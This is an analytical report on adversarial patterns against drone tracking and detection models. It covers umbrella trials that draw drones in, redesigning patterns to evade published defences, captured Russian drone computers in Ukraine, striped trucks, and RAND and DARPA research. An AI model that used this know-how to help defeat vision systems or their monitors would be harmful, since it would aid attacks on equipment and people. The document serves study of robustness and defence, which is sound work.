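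Because the drone keeps the tracker's box at a constant size, the distance it closes depends on how far the pattern shrinks the box. Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀ from a person of size sₕ, so that the box measures f·sₕ/d₀ pixels. The person then opens an umbrella of size sᵤ, and the new box is only a fraction r as wide as the umbrella. At distance d this box measures r·f·sᵤ/d pixels. The drone moves in until the two sizes match, which happens at

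d = r · (sᵤ / sₕ) · d₀

If the umbrella is as large as the person and r is one half, a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 6. The paper defines r as a ratio of areas, but its proof and this example use a ratio of lengths.

r has to fall to about 0.04 to bring the same drone within half a metre. An ordinary pattern cannot do this because the tracker locks onto one fixed part of the umbrella, and the drone stops when that part fills a large enough box. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the drone's whole approach. Their program enlarges the umbrella step by step, as the drone would see it, and adjusts the pattern to keep the tracker's box small enough at each step. The finished pattern contains a series of smaller and smaller shapes, and the tracker locks onto a smaller part of it as the drone comes closer.

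#### Trackers whose weights the researchers had

The physical white-box test used printed umbrellas and the researchers' own drone. For safety, rather than flying the drone, an operator carried it towards the umbrella until the tracker's box had returned to its original size. The researchers did seven runs for each combination of umbrella and tracker, with starting distances from 6 to 12 metres.

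The umbrellas designed with the simulated approach brought the drone within half a metre in all 14 runs, on two trackers. The simpler umbrellas never did so in 28 runs on four trackers. Every run ended within 9 metres, and all but one ended within 6, but these figures are much less informative because some runs started inside 9 metres.

The person and location were the same as in the videos used for the design. Carrying the drone by hand also removed the effects of wind, momentum and any delay in the flight controls. The test shows that the tracker's error can persist throughout the approach, but it is weaker evidence that it would do so with a drone in flight.

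In a separate test with a 4K phone camera, the umbrellas worked well at 20 metres, and some still had an effect at 30 or 40 metres. They also have to face the camera. In simulation, the attack still worked with an aiming error of about 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30 degrees.

#### Commercial drones

In the black-box tests, the researchers flew each of the three commercial drones ten times.

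| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

The researchers used a net gun to catch a DJI Mini 4 Pro that the umbrella had drawn in. They suspect the two lighter drones lack the Mini's checks on the tracker. The trade site DroneXL adds that the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, so it has nothing on board to check the camera against.

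Six successes in ten flights give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate from about 30 to 80 percent. But the effect seems to come from the pattern, because none of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, and another patterned umbrella with a similar spread of light and dark also failed.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. The researchers had designed its pattern for a public tracker called MixFormer, without the simulated approach. The pattern contains a shape that looks like a standing person, and it had also transferred best between public trackers in computer tests.

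Those computer tests give the clearest indication of what the weights add. Umbrellas designed with the simulated approach scored 54 percent on the tracker they were made for and 4 percent on the others. The simpler umbrellas scored 34 percent on the tracker they were made for and 13 percent on the others. The scores average over lenient and strict definitions of success, so they are not the share of drones that would come closer. The pattern that drew the drone in furthest also depended most on having the right model.

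An enemy could also use a pattern that works only occasionally to catch one observation drone intact in a net, extract its tracker's weights and use them to design a stronger pattern for the rest. A netted drone is likely to be in far better condition than one that has crashed.

#### Defences

Xie and colleagues tested three published defences, two on recorded video and one in a flight simulator. All three check whether the tracker's output is plausible.

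PercepGuard checks whether the box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. It flagged 61 percent of the ordinary attacks, but only 3 percent after the researchers redesigned the pattern to produce a box with human proportions.

VOGUES looks for a human body inside the bounding box and checks its pose. It caught 89 percent of ordinary attacks and 52 percent of redesigned ones, but it also raised a false alarm for 66 percent of plain umbrellas.

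VisionGuard monitors the drone's movement for sudden changes. It missed the attack at every setting the researchers tried, because the tracker's box shrinks gradually and the drone approaches smoothly.

The redesigned patterns were only slightly weaker. On MixFormer, the score fell from 79 to 77 percent when they were redesigned to get past PercepGuard, and to 69 percent when they were redesigned to get past VOGUES. However, the attacker knew how each defence worked. A force that kept its defences secret might do better, until the enemy recovered a drone carrying them.

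### False targets

The overhead trials all measured how well targets were hidden. The umbrella with the human shape works more like a decoy, because the tracker switches from the real person to a smaller false one.

A decoy does not always require a model. Xie and colleagues also simulated an umbrella showing a photograph of the tracked person, which scored 36 percent on average, slightly more than the optimised pattern without the simulated approach. With a different person in a different place, the photograph's score fell to 13 percent, compared with 34 percent for the best optimised umbrellas. They report no flights with the photograph, so it is unclear whether it would have fooled the commercial drones as the human-shaped pattern did.

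A decoy is more likely to fool a detector at least once when the detector sees it in many frames. If a detector marks a false rocket launcher in only 5 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in 100 frames is over 99 percent. A rule that requires several detections in a row would reject most of these false detections, and a pilot who looks at the picture might reject them too.

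Builders can make a realistic plywood launcher without a captured model. With a captured model, they could photograph cheaper versions, run the pictures through it and keep the cheapest version that the model still identifies as a launcher. This could save money and time, but none of these trials measured how much.

### Infrared

The patterns in these trials were all made for ordinary colour cameras. A thermal camera records heat from surfaces, so two printed colours at the same temperature can look almost identical in its images. A roof poster would probably appear as a plain sheet, and a warm engine could still reveal the truck.

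An attacker could try to make a thermal pattern from materials that differ in temperature or in how well they radiate heat. The attacker would have to design it using thermal images instead of photographs, and its contrasts would change as the engine cools or the sun heats the metal. The success rates for printed patterns can't be used to predict how well it would work. If a drone compares images from thermal and visible-light cameras, the attacker has to fool both at once.

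### Military conditions that the trials left out

The researchers in these trials attacked public models, their own fine-tuned versions of them, and consumer products, but no military detectors. A military detector could be harder to fool if its makers trained it on camouflaged and damaged vehicles, or easier if they had only a few photographs of each vehicle type.

The trials also used short distances, with overhead cameras 40 and 60 metres up and commercial drones starting no more than 12 metres away. The Ukrainian test of guided drones required a lock from at least 500 metres. A pattern that works at 60 metres but not at 500 might still protect a truck by breaking the lock late in the attack, but by then the drone could be close enough to hit the truck by flying straight on.

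A human pilot can make a pattern less useful even if it fools the detector. In the TNO scenario, the detector screens the images before anyone sees them. But the pilot of a small attack drone often watches the live video, and a bright poster on a roof would attract attention. The pilot could then steer by hand for as long as the radio link lasts.

The trials also never sent several drones with the same weights against one patterned vehicle from different directions, so they provide no estimate of how often identical copies fail together. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this could depend heavily on the view, since the detector's score for one white car fell by between 25 and 80 percent across different posters, sites and light. A direct test would be cheap by military standards. Half a dozen drones with the same public detector would approach one painted truck from different sides,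 starting at 500 metres, and testers would count how many lose the truck on the same run.

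## Battlefield reports from Ukraine in 2026

Ukrainian investigators regularly recover AI computers from Russian weapons, and Russian commentators claim that their side has examined an American-made drone in the same way. Both armies also disguise vehicles and buildings against machine vision. Public reports do not establish whether anyone has used a captured model to design a disguise.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

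On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about a dozen kilometres from the front. One of them, a mass-produced fixed-wing Molniya flying in a group of about six, failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

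The New York Times published its investigation of the attack on 24 August. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the team that examined the wreckage told the paper that no pilot had chosen the final target. They believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where onboard software would pick out an object, probably a propane tank. Until then, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow a target that an operator had already chosen.

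The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also fly a preset route without a radio link, so this does not prove that the drones chose their own targets. Stronger evidence comes from code that Ukrainian experts read from an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. They say it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

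Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita reports her view more cautiously, as true only if the findings about the attack prove correct.

The hardware is better confirmed than the software. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, the reporters photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both were Jetson Orins. The only account of what was on the computers comes from the Ukrainian side. The other outlets retell the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm it.

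It is also unclear which computers the experts read. Meduza describes an unencrypted module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware describes modules from the attack and from intact test drones. The New York Times article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

The unexploded drones matter most to the question of capture. A strike drone's warhead should destroy its computer, but some of these warheads failed and left the drones largely intact. Before 6 July, Ukraine had also found similar wreckage with a camera, a small computer and no antenna. A maker who relies on the explosion to protect the model therefore needs every warhead to work.

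### What the modules revealed

The experts also viewed the drone's terrain images, which could help a defender even without the model. If several recovered drones carried pictures of the same valley or road, Ukraine could put nets or gun crews there. A defender can also learn from the target classes which objects need hiding.

None of the accounts mentions the model's weights, but they must have been on board, because a drone without a radio link cannot fetch its model in flight. If nothing on the module was encrypted, the experts could almost certainly have copied the weights as well. They may have done so without reporting it, or they may have had no use for the weights.

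Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the New York Times that the system had learned to track particular objects in virtual reality. If he means that its developers trained it on computer-generated scenes, real petrol stations may already differ somewhat from its training images. That could make the system easier to fool with an odd-looking object, although developers can reduce this problem by varying the simulated scenes.

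Investigators with modules from several drones could also compare the weight files to see whether they are identical, which would test the assumption that one captured model represents many units. No outlet reports such a comparison, so it is unknown whether even the six drones in that group shared a model.

### Plastic sheeting around propane tanks

People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. Tom's Hardware lists this among the city's defences, along with about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting. Unlike the netting, the sheeting helps only if it changes what a drone's model detects.

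No source found says that anyone used the weights to optimise the sheeting. Somebody may have guessed that a tank with a broken outline would be harder to recognise. Or Ukrainian engineers could have photographed a few arrangements and run the pictures through a captured module, which would require a working computer but no access to the weights. The accounts do not support either explanation over the other.

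The city may have chosen to cover even the propane tanks without using the captured code. Rzeczpospolita reports that local services told the New York Times the drones had targeted petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. The city could have worked out what to cover from where the drones struck.

None of the outlets reports whether the sheeting has worked. The drone of 6 July missed because it hit a building, so a disguised tank would not have saved the three people it killed. It is also unclear what such a drone does when it recognises nothing on its list. It might crash harmlessly or dive at something else nearby. For a city, making an armed drone miss its target is less valuable than shooting it down over a field.

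The model may also have changed since the attack. Russia is thought to have begun AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said the Russians were still training the technology, looking for errors and preparing to correct them. A pattern computed from a module recovered in July might therefore be used against a different model in September.

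### Other recovered modules

Ukraine has found similar computers in several other Russian weapons. In June 2025, its military intelligence agency (GUR or DIU) took apart a V2U drone, which Russia had used in combat since that February, and found a Jetson Orin mounted on a Chinese circuit board. The V2U is a loitering munition, which searches an area for a target and then dives on it. Weeks later, a Ukrainian general said the MS001, an upgraded version of the long-range Shahed drone, used the same type of module to recognise objects.

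Ukrainian forces intercepted another V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. On 16 March 2026, they shot down a drone over Kyiv that GUR identified as a Lancet, a widely used loitering munition. An operator steers the Lancet in real time, but GUR said Russia was trying to add autonomous guidance with modules based on Nvidia's Jetson, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack*.

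In August, GUR announced that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in Russia's S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. The agency said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, according to *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. The Insider reports that the module's markings date it to March 2025.

Including the Molniya, such computers have been recovered from five types of weapon, enough to call their recovery routine. But GUR publishes these finds to argue for tighter sanctions. Its entries on the Lancet and a smaller drone, the Scalpel, identify 62 electronic components, mostly foreign, and include interactive 3D models of the weapons. A parts list can show that a computer was on board, but not whether it still worked or whether anyone read its storage. GUR would also have good reason not to disclose that it had copied an AI model.

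A cruise missile and a small drone with the same hardware are unlikely to have the same model weights, because they probably have to detect different targets from different distances. But Ukrainian engineers who have learned to read one Jetson Orin will find the next one easier to read.

### Striped trucks

Russian crews have tried to disguise their trucks from Ukrainian drones. By 1 June 2026, pictures on Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels showed army trucks covered in black and white stripes, according to Dnes.bg's *Зебрите“ камиони на Путин объркват украинските дронове с ИИ*. Ukraine had been attacking Russian supply routes far behind the front, and these strikes roughly quadrupled between February and May. Tochnyi, a group that analyses public footage, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May.

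Ukraine uses several drones for these attacks, including the Hornet, a polystyrene drone from the United States. Estimates of its price range from $4,600 to $6,000. Its developers trained its recognition software on thousands of hours of video of Russian military targets, and it connects to its operators through the Starlink satellite network.

According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the Hornet reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" attack mode. The AI may flag an object on the video, the operator selects it, and the drone dives on it. This could let one operator oversee several drones. An operator watching one video could spot a striped truck without help, but an operator watching five might look closely only when the software flags something. The stripes would then protect a truck by keeping the software from flagging it, even though anyone who looked would notice them.

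Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with each type of target. For Russian trucks, dark green paint and the letter Z would be obvious cues. He said that painting a truck with dazzling stripes would certainly affect the detector's performance if its training pictures contained no such patterns. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution" and thought the tactic might work better than many people realise.

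Both experts therefore describe an out-of-distribution disguise, which requires no captured drone. Neither reports having tested a Hornet. Computer tests by Woo and Lee lend their view some support, since a random roof poster produced most of the drop in a detector's average precision. But the stripes leave the truck's shape unchanged, so they might hardly affect a detector that relies mainly on shape.

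An Economist article, which Infobae published in Spanish, explains the striped trucks by comparing them to the plastic turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle. It cites Humphreys as saying that efforts against machine vision in Ukraine work on the same principle, by covering expected features with unexpected ones. That describes the stripes well, but the turtle's designers computed its pattern from the classifier's gradients, and nothing suggests that the truck crews did anything similar.

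De Cubber also explained that developers can't easily counter such a disguise by making the detector less strict. They define its targets narrowly so that a model that recognises military buses will ignore school buses. Military and civilian vehicles share the roads where Hornets look for targets, so a model that accepts any truck-shaped object would detect more striped trucks but also flag more civilian trucks.

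Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. Developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Pictures of a Russian truck with black and white swirls instead of stripes had already appeared. However, developers may not need to wait for new photographs, since they could add random patterns to their existing pictures of trucks, which might also prepare the model for the next design.

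Once the model has learned to recognise stripes, they could become a liability. Few civilian trucks have zebra stripes, so the pattern would help the model tell military vehicles from other traffic. Each crew would then have to repaint its vehicle, while developers could send the same update to many drones.

Brave1, the Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but its spokesman would not discuss specifics. In The Economist's article, a Brave1 spokesman said Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 has an interest in saying this and offered no figures.

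### Objections to the stripes and reports of results

Many analysts doubt that the stripes do much while people still choose the targets. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which Dnes.bg quotes, expected little more than a psychological effect if an operator spotted a striped truck. An operator with a thermal camera might not notice the paint. Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?* repeats both objections and adds that the tactic may be overrated because a human operator still makes the final decision in the vast majority of attacks.

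The objection about human operators is weaker where the operator relies on the software to find targets, and it does not apply to a drone that attacks without approval. Brave1 says a human always authorises a strike, but Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. If such systems spread, disguises that fool only machines will become more useful.

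During the day, strong sun can heat black stripes more than white ones, so the pattern might still appear faintly in a thermal image.

Another objection, in УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, is less convincing. Ukrainian experts argued that dazzle paint on First World War ships was meant to mislead optical rangefinders and worked only for large ships at long distances, so it makes practically no sense against machine vision, which operates on different principles. This shows that the naval precedent is irrelevant, but the stripes could still confuse a detector for reasons unrelated to rangefinding.

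There is little evidence from the field. Цензор.НЕТ's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку з боєприпасами для РСЗВ "Ураган"* reports that operators from SIGNUM, a battalion of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, found a Russian truck carrying rockets for the Uragan launcher and destroyed it with a strike drone. The truck's crew had repainted it in bright civilian colours, apparently to hide it from AI-guided drones.

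This truck had no stripes, and according to the report, the operators, not a detector, found it. The software might have missed it. Ukrainian units also publish videos of the trucks they hit, but they have no videos of trucks that pass unnoticed. One successful strike is therefore very weak evidence of how often the disguise fails.

A fair test would compare how often striped and ordinary trucks get hit on the same roads. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of trucks have stripes but only 10 percent of the trucks hit do. A striped truck would then be 44 percent as likely to be hit as an ordinary one (10/20 divided by 90/80). Analysts could count striped trucks in strike videos, but they would also need to know what share of all trucks on those roads had stripes. They would have to allow for differences in routes and cargo too, since crews might paint the trucks they send into the most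 danger.

Aktuálně.cz reports that stripes and similar patterns are increasingly replacing ordinary camouflage. Crews may have seen them work, or they may be trying them without evidence because they are frightened and paint is cheap. According to The Economist, some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to hinder Ukrainian interceptors.

### Tyres on aircraft

A similar disguise appeared in 2023, when images showed valuable Russian aircraft parked with tyres on their wings, which baffled observers. According to RFE/RL, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described the tyres in 2024 as a "classic unclassified example" of concealment. With tyres on top of the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

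Moore was in a good position to know, and her statement about the tyres' effect on actual models is firmer than anything published about the stripes. But she did not name the models, give an error rate or say that tyres had saved an aircraft from an attack. The tyres may have affected software that analyses satellite pictures without affecting any weapon that Ukraine used.

Tyres could plausibly have this effect without a computed pattern, since even large random patches on aircraft weakened the detector in the TNO simulations. Rows of tyres also hide part of the wings and break up their edges. They have practical advantages over paint, because a ground crew can remove them before a flight and the aircraft is parked while it needs protection.

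Russia has also painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on the ground at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Like the tyres, these decoys require only a rough idea of how the missile or its operators identify targets.

### Russian claims about captured Hornets

If Russia has captured a Hornet, it could try to compute a better pattern than stripes. On 14 July 2026, Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели* (2026) reported a claim by Yuri Knutov, a Russian commentator on air defence, that electronic warfare had forced a Hornet to land undamaged and that specialists had then studied its software. According to Knutov, the drone normally looks for tanks and armoured personnel carriers, but when its battery runs low it may destroy itself against another target, including a civilian vehicle. He claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had altered the code to allow this.

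Newsbash says the software permits attacks on buses, ambulances and fire engines. This claim helps Russian propaganda portray Ukraine as a danger to civilians. Newsbash publishes no code or test results and cites no independent examiner. Russia may well have captured a Hornet, since Ukraine uses many of them over Russian-held territory, but the claim about ambulances needs much stronger evidence.

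Also in July, the Russian company Ten told the state news agency TASS that the Hornet uses a single-board computer with a Qualcomm chip of a kind found in smartphones, according to Lenta.ru. Ten identified the machine-vision software as PRISMA but did not say whether or how it had obtained a drone. The company develops drone detectors, so it may gain from publicity about the threat.

The Russian accounts are hard to reconcile. Newsbash describes PRISMA as a Palantir platform that shows Ukrainian commanders flight paths and target coordinates, not as software on the drone. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, had said in June that Hornets "ignore" Russian electronic warfare because they navigate by camera, yet electronic warfare supposedly brought down Knutov's Hornet. Both men could be right if, for example, jamming works only in some conditions, but the reports do not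 explain the difference.

In October, Kuzyakin told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the Hornet's "smart AI" was a myth. According to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he said the drone flies a known direction and distance from its launch point, turns along a road stored in its map, and then searches for the types of object in its database. That last step could also describe an ordinary detector with a fixed list of classes, so his account does not rule out a trained model. He did not say that he had examined a captured drone.

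None of these reports mentions copied weights or a pattern designed from them. The stripes had also appeared by 1 June, six weeks before Newsbash reported Knutov's claim, so the reported examination is not evidence that they came from a captured model. The two could still be linked, because the Newsbash report does not date the drone's landing and Russia may have recovered other Hornets earlier.

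If the Qualcomm claim is right, the phone experiments may be a better guide to the Hornet than the work on Nvidia boards, but nobody has publicly reported how the Hornet stores its model.

### The five conditions in each case

The table shows what was reported about each of the five conditions for a captured model to endanger the other units that run it. "Not reported" means the accounts covered here do not mention the condition, though one side may have met it in secret.

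| Case | 1. Usable device recovered | 2. Model readable | 3. Input designed with the model | 4. Input used outdoors | 5. Same model still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia drones and sheeting | Yes | Probably; weights not mentioned | Not reported | Sheeting in use, effect unknown | Unknown |
| V2U, Shahed MS, S-71M and Lancet | Computers found, condition mostly unknown | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
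| Striped trucks | No link to a capture reported | Not reported | Not reported | Stripes in use, effect unknown | Unknown; Ukraine says it adapts |
| Captured Hornets | Claimed | Claimed for some software; weights not mentioned | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
| Tyres on aircraft | No link to a capture reported | Not reported | Not reported | Tyres in use; some models affected, according to Moore | Unknown |

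We found no public report of anyone capturing a model's weights, using them to optimise an adversarial pattern and then deploying that pattern. The Zaporizhzhia case comes closest. Accounts of it describe recovered computers, readable software and a countermeasure, but they do not link the countermeasure to the weights.

An army that had used a captured model to design an attack would have good reason to hide it, because an announcement would prompt the enemy to change the model. The absence of a report is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Photographs might provide a clue. A computed pattern loses some of its effect when painters copy it inaccurately, so a workshop using one would probably try to make every truck look the same. The same irregular pattern on dozens of vehicles would be more suspicious than stripes that vary, although a workshop could also paint identical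 patterns with a stencil and no AI model.

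## Analysts' assessments of whether such attacks are worth mounting

Nobody has reported an attack computed from a captured model, possibly because such an attack isn't worth the effort. Zhang and colleagues at RAND came close to that conclusion for attacks that hide objects from US military AI. They finished the research in August 2021 and published it in 2022, so their success rates describe old models and old attacks. Their reasoning is less dated, but there is less evidence for some of it than their conclusions suggest.

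### RAND's scenario

In the scenario, US forces use cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. People have time to review only a small part of this material, so AI models go through it and a person checks what they detect. The enemy wants the models to miss the asset because, as in the TNO scenario, nobody would then look at the picture.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the enemy can change only physical things, such as paint or the signals it transmits. An enemy that had broken into the American network could alter pixels directly, but it could also do far more damage in other ways.

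In many of the tests the attacker had white-box access, which the researchers treat as the attacker's best case. A captured device with readable weights provides this access, so those tests in effect start from a successful capture. The researchers also stress that attacks are model-specific. They offer their success rates as illustrations and recommend that the Pentagon measure the rates on the models it uses.

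### How much the attacker needs to know

The RAND group's test on small images also included three levels of attacker knowledge between full and none. The classifier in that test scored 73 percent without an attack.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | 8 |
| Architecture and training data | 10 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Architecture only | 15 |
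| Neither | 18 |

An attacker with the training data and the architecture did almost as well as one with the weights. A leak of the training photographs could therefore be nearly as bad for a maker as the loss of a drone. Blurring the least informed attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera lowered that attacker's result by only two more points.

These gaps may be larger in practice. The researchers suggest that their picture collection is so uniform that any surrogate trained on it resembles the target. An enemy training a surrogate on its own drone footage, which would differ more from the maker's, would gain more from having the real weights.

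The same experiment shows how much accuracy a force could lose by splitting its training data to make spare models. When the researchers split the training pictures three ways, each of the three models kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy under the attack that left the full model with 18 percent. If the enemy steals the model with probability q, the full model keeps 18 − 10q percent on average, since its accuracy is 8 percent after a theft and 18 percent otherwise. If the force always notices a theft and switches to a spare, the split models keep about 11 percent either way, so splitting the data gives higher average accuracy only if q is above 0.7. A maker with enough pictures to train several models at full strength would not face this trade-off.

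They also tried scrambling each picture before the model processed it, in a way the attacker could not copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent. The defense would probably fail once a drone was captured, because the drone has to carry the scrambling method.

### The Jeep

For the outdoor trial, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with printed patches on the vehicle and on the ground along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors.

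Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. In the published examples from about that height, the detectors still found the Jeep, but as two objects. That would make a vehicle count wrong, but an attack drone could still dive at either detected object.

The researchers conclude that the enemy would have to paint patterns the size of football fields, which is practical only for targets that hardly move. They were considering an aircraft at 25,000 feet, possibly 250 kilometres away. A small attack drone comes much closer, so the pattern could be smaller, but its size would still have to increase with distance. If a pattern 1 metre wide fails beyond 30 metres, one that works at 500 metres with the same camera would have to be about 17 metres wide, nearly three times the length of a 6-metre truck.

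They also calculate that, if video frames are treated as independent, a pattern that works in 99 percent of them would still expose a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average.

### Radar and radio

Commanders are tempted to use AI on radar images because only trained analysts can read them. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that bounce a radar pulse back and show up as bright spots. Placing reflectors on the vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, while scattering them at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56 percent. They advise against the tactic because a bright spot also attracts attention.

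In the test on intercepted speech, a model had to recognise who was talking. The computed attack in the table adds almost inaudible noise.

| What the speaker's side did to the recording | Speakers identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 |
| Lowered the volume | 75 |
| Added computed noise | 70 |
| Added ordinary static | 56 |
| Reduced the sampling rate | 32 |

This comparison is the main evidence for the study's claim that ordinary techniques are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial ones, but it is unfair because the computed noise was built to defeat a different kind of model, one that turns speech into text. Against that kind of model, the noise succeeded 100 percent of the time on audio files. A fairer objection to the noise, which the researchers also raise, is that it did not survive being played into a microphone and sent by radio. In another radio test, even unaltered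 recordings arrived too noisy for the transcription model.

The last defence the study proposes is to compare several sensors, since paint on a roof does not affect radar. The researchers warn against a simple majority vote, because the majority can be wrong. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three kinds of sensor had failed to identify her correctly. Cheap attack drones often have only one camera and no other sensor to compare it with.

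### What later trials changed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects are possible in theory but infeasible in most cases. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples.

That conclusion now looks too strong at short range. The FlyTrap umbrella drew in commercial drones whose model weights the attackers never had, although it attacks a tracker, a type of model the RAND group did not test. Du and colleagues' roof posters still lowered a detector's confidence from 60 metres up, twice the height at which the Jeep's patches stopped working, but often by no more than a random poster might have. Neither trial tested a pattern at 500 metres, the minimum lock-on distance in the Ukrainian test, and the RAND group's doubts still stand at that range.

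### The case for concern

Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, expected the enemy to capture AI equipment routinely. He was then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, writing for the university's Belfer Center, a policy institute.

Radio links will not carry enough data on a battlefield, so armies will put models on the devices. The enemy will recover some of those devices and can use the model files to work out which patterns fool the models. Military training images are expensive to collect, so the services will share them, along with models and tools. One loss then exposes every system that depends on the same material. Comiter therefore wants armies to treat a captured model as they would a captured aircraft, and to keep a record of which systems share data and models so that they already know what else a loss exposes.

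Events in Ukraine have since confirmed the first two steps. Comiter ran no experiments, so the rest relies on laboratory work by others. He answers the objection that such attacks are too difficult by noting that deepfakes also required advanced research until somebody packaged the method in an app that amateurs could use. The comparison works for computing a pattern but less well for using it in the field, because an app cannot paint the pattern on a truck or make it visible from half a kilometre away.

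One of Comiter's examples also weakens the case for worrying about capture in particular. In it, an air force trains a model to recognise enemy aircraft by radar and guards the data perfectly. The enemy owns the aircraft, so it can record the same radar signatures, train its own model and attack that instead. An army could do the same with its own trucks.

Comiter writes that AI weaknesses cannot be patched, while Zhang and colleagues write that it is often trivial to update a model against an attack once someone has detected it. These claims can both be true, because retraining can stop a model from being fooled by one pattern, as it did with the radar reflectors, and still leave it vulnerable to others.

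Both also expect attacks to be hard to notice. Comiter adds that a careful enemy would keep a working pattern secret by saving it for extremely important moments. If so, a model could perform normally for months after its capture and then fail at a critical moment.

### What DARPA has built and begun

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has run one programme on defences and begun another on testing. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) complained that existing defences were built against specific attacks known in advance, and wanted new ones that would also stop other attacks. Intel, working with the Georgia Institute of Technology, was the main contractor for one four-year effort.

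The best-documented results are tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed for trying defences against known attacks in different scenarios. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers attacks on a model's inputs, its training data and the secrecy of the model itself. The programme's manager, Bruce Draper, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that techniques for defending already-trained models were "brand new", as were the attacks. In March 2024 an official announced that the defensive technology had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

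A drone maker could use such tools to attack its own detector as an enemy with a captured copy would, and find out beforehand how bad the loss might be, but the tools don't make the detector harder to fool.

DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target and still work well against defences. This is bad for anyone who fields a model, but it makes capturing one less valuable, since attackers have less need of its weights.

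The newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to create a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that the US could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* justifies the programme by saying that the risks of such attacks "remain largely unknown", because researchers have tested them mostly in simulations or well-controlled surroundings and nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. This is more cautious than the RAND group's "infeasible in most cases", and probably fairer for small drones, which the RAND scenario did not include.

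Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, thinks research has concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other targets, including the sensors, the data links and the system's surroundings. An enemy would also learn about most of these from a captured drone. The enemy might learn more from how the drone crops and resizes each frame than from the weights, if a simple attack on that step is enough.

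DARPA says in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a list of answers for bidders, that the red team will also have access to details of the vehicles and drones from the programme's launch. It suggests budgeting for some equipment. DARPA does not specify there whether the details include model weights. If they do, SABER could become the first public programme to measure how much a captured model helps an attacker in outdoor conditions.

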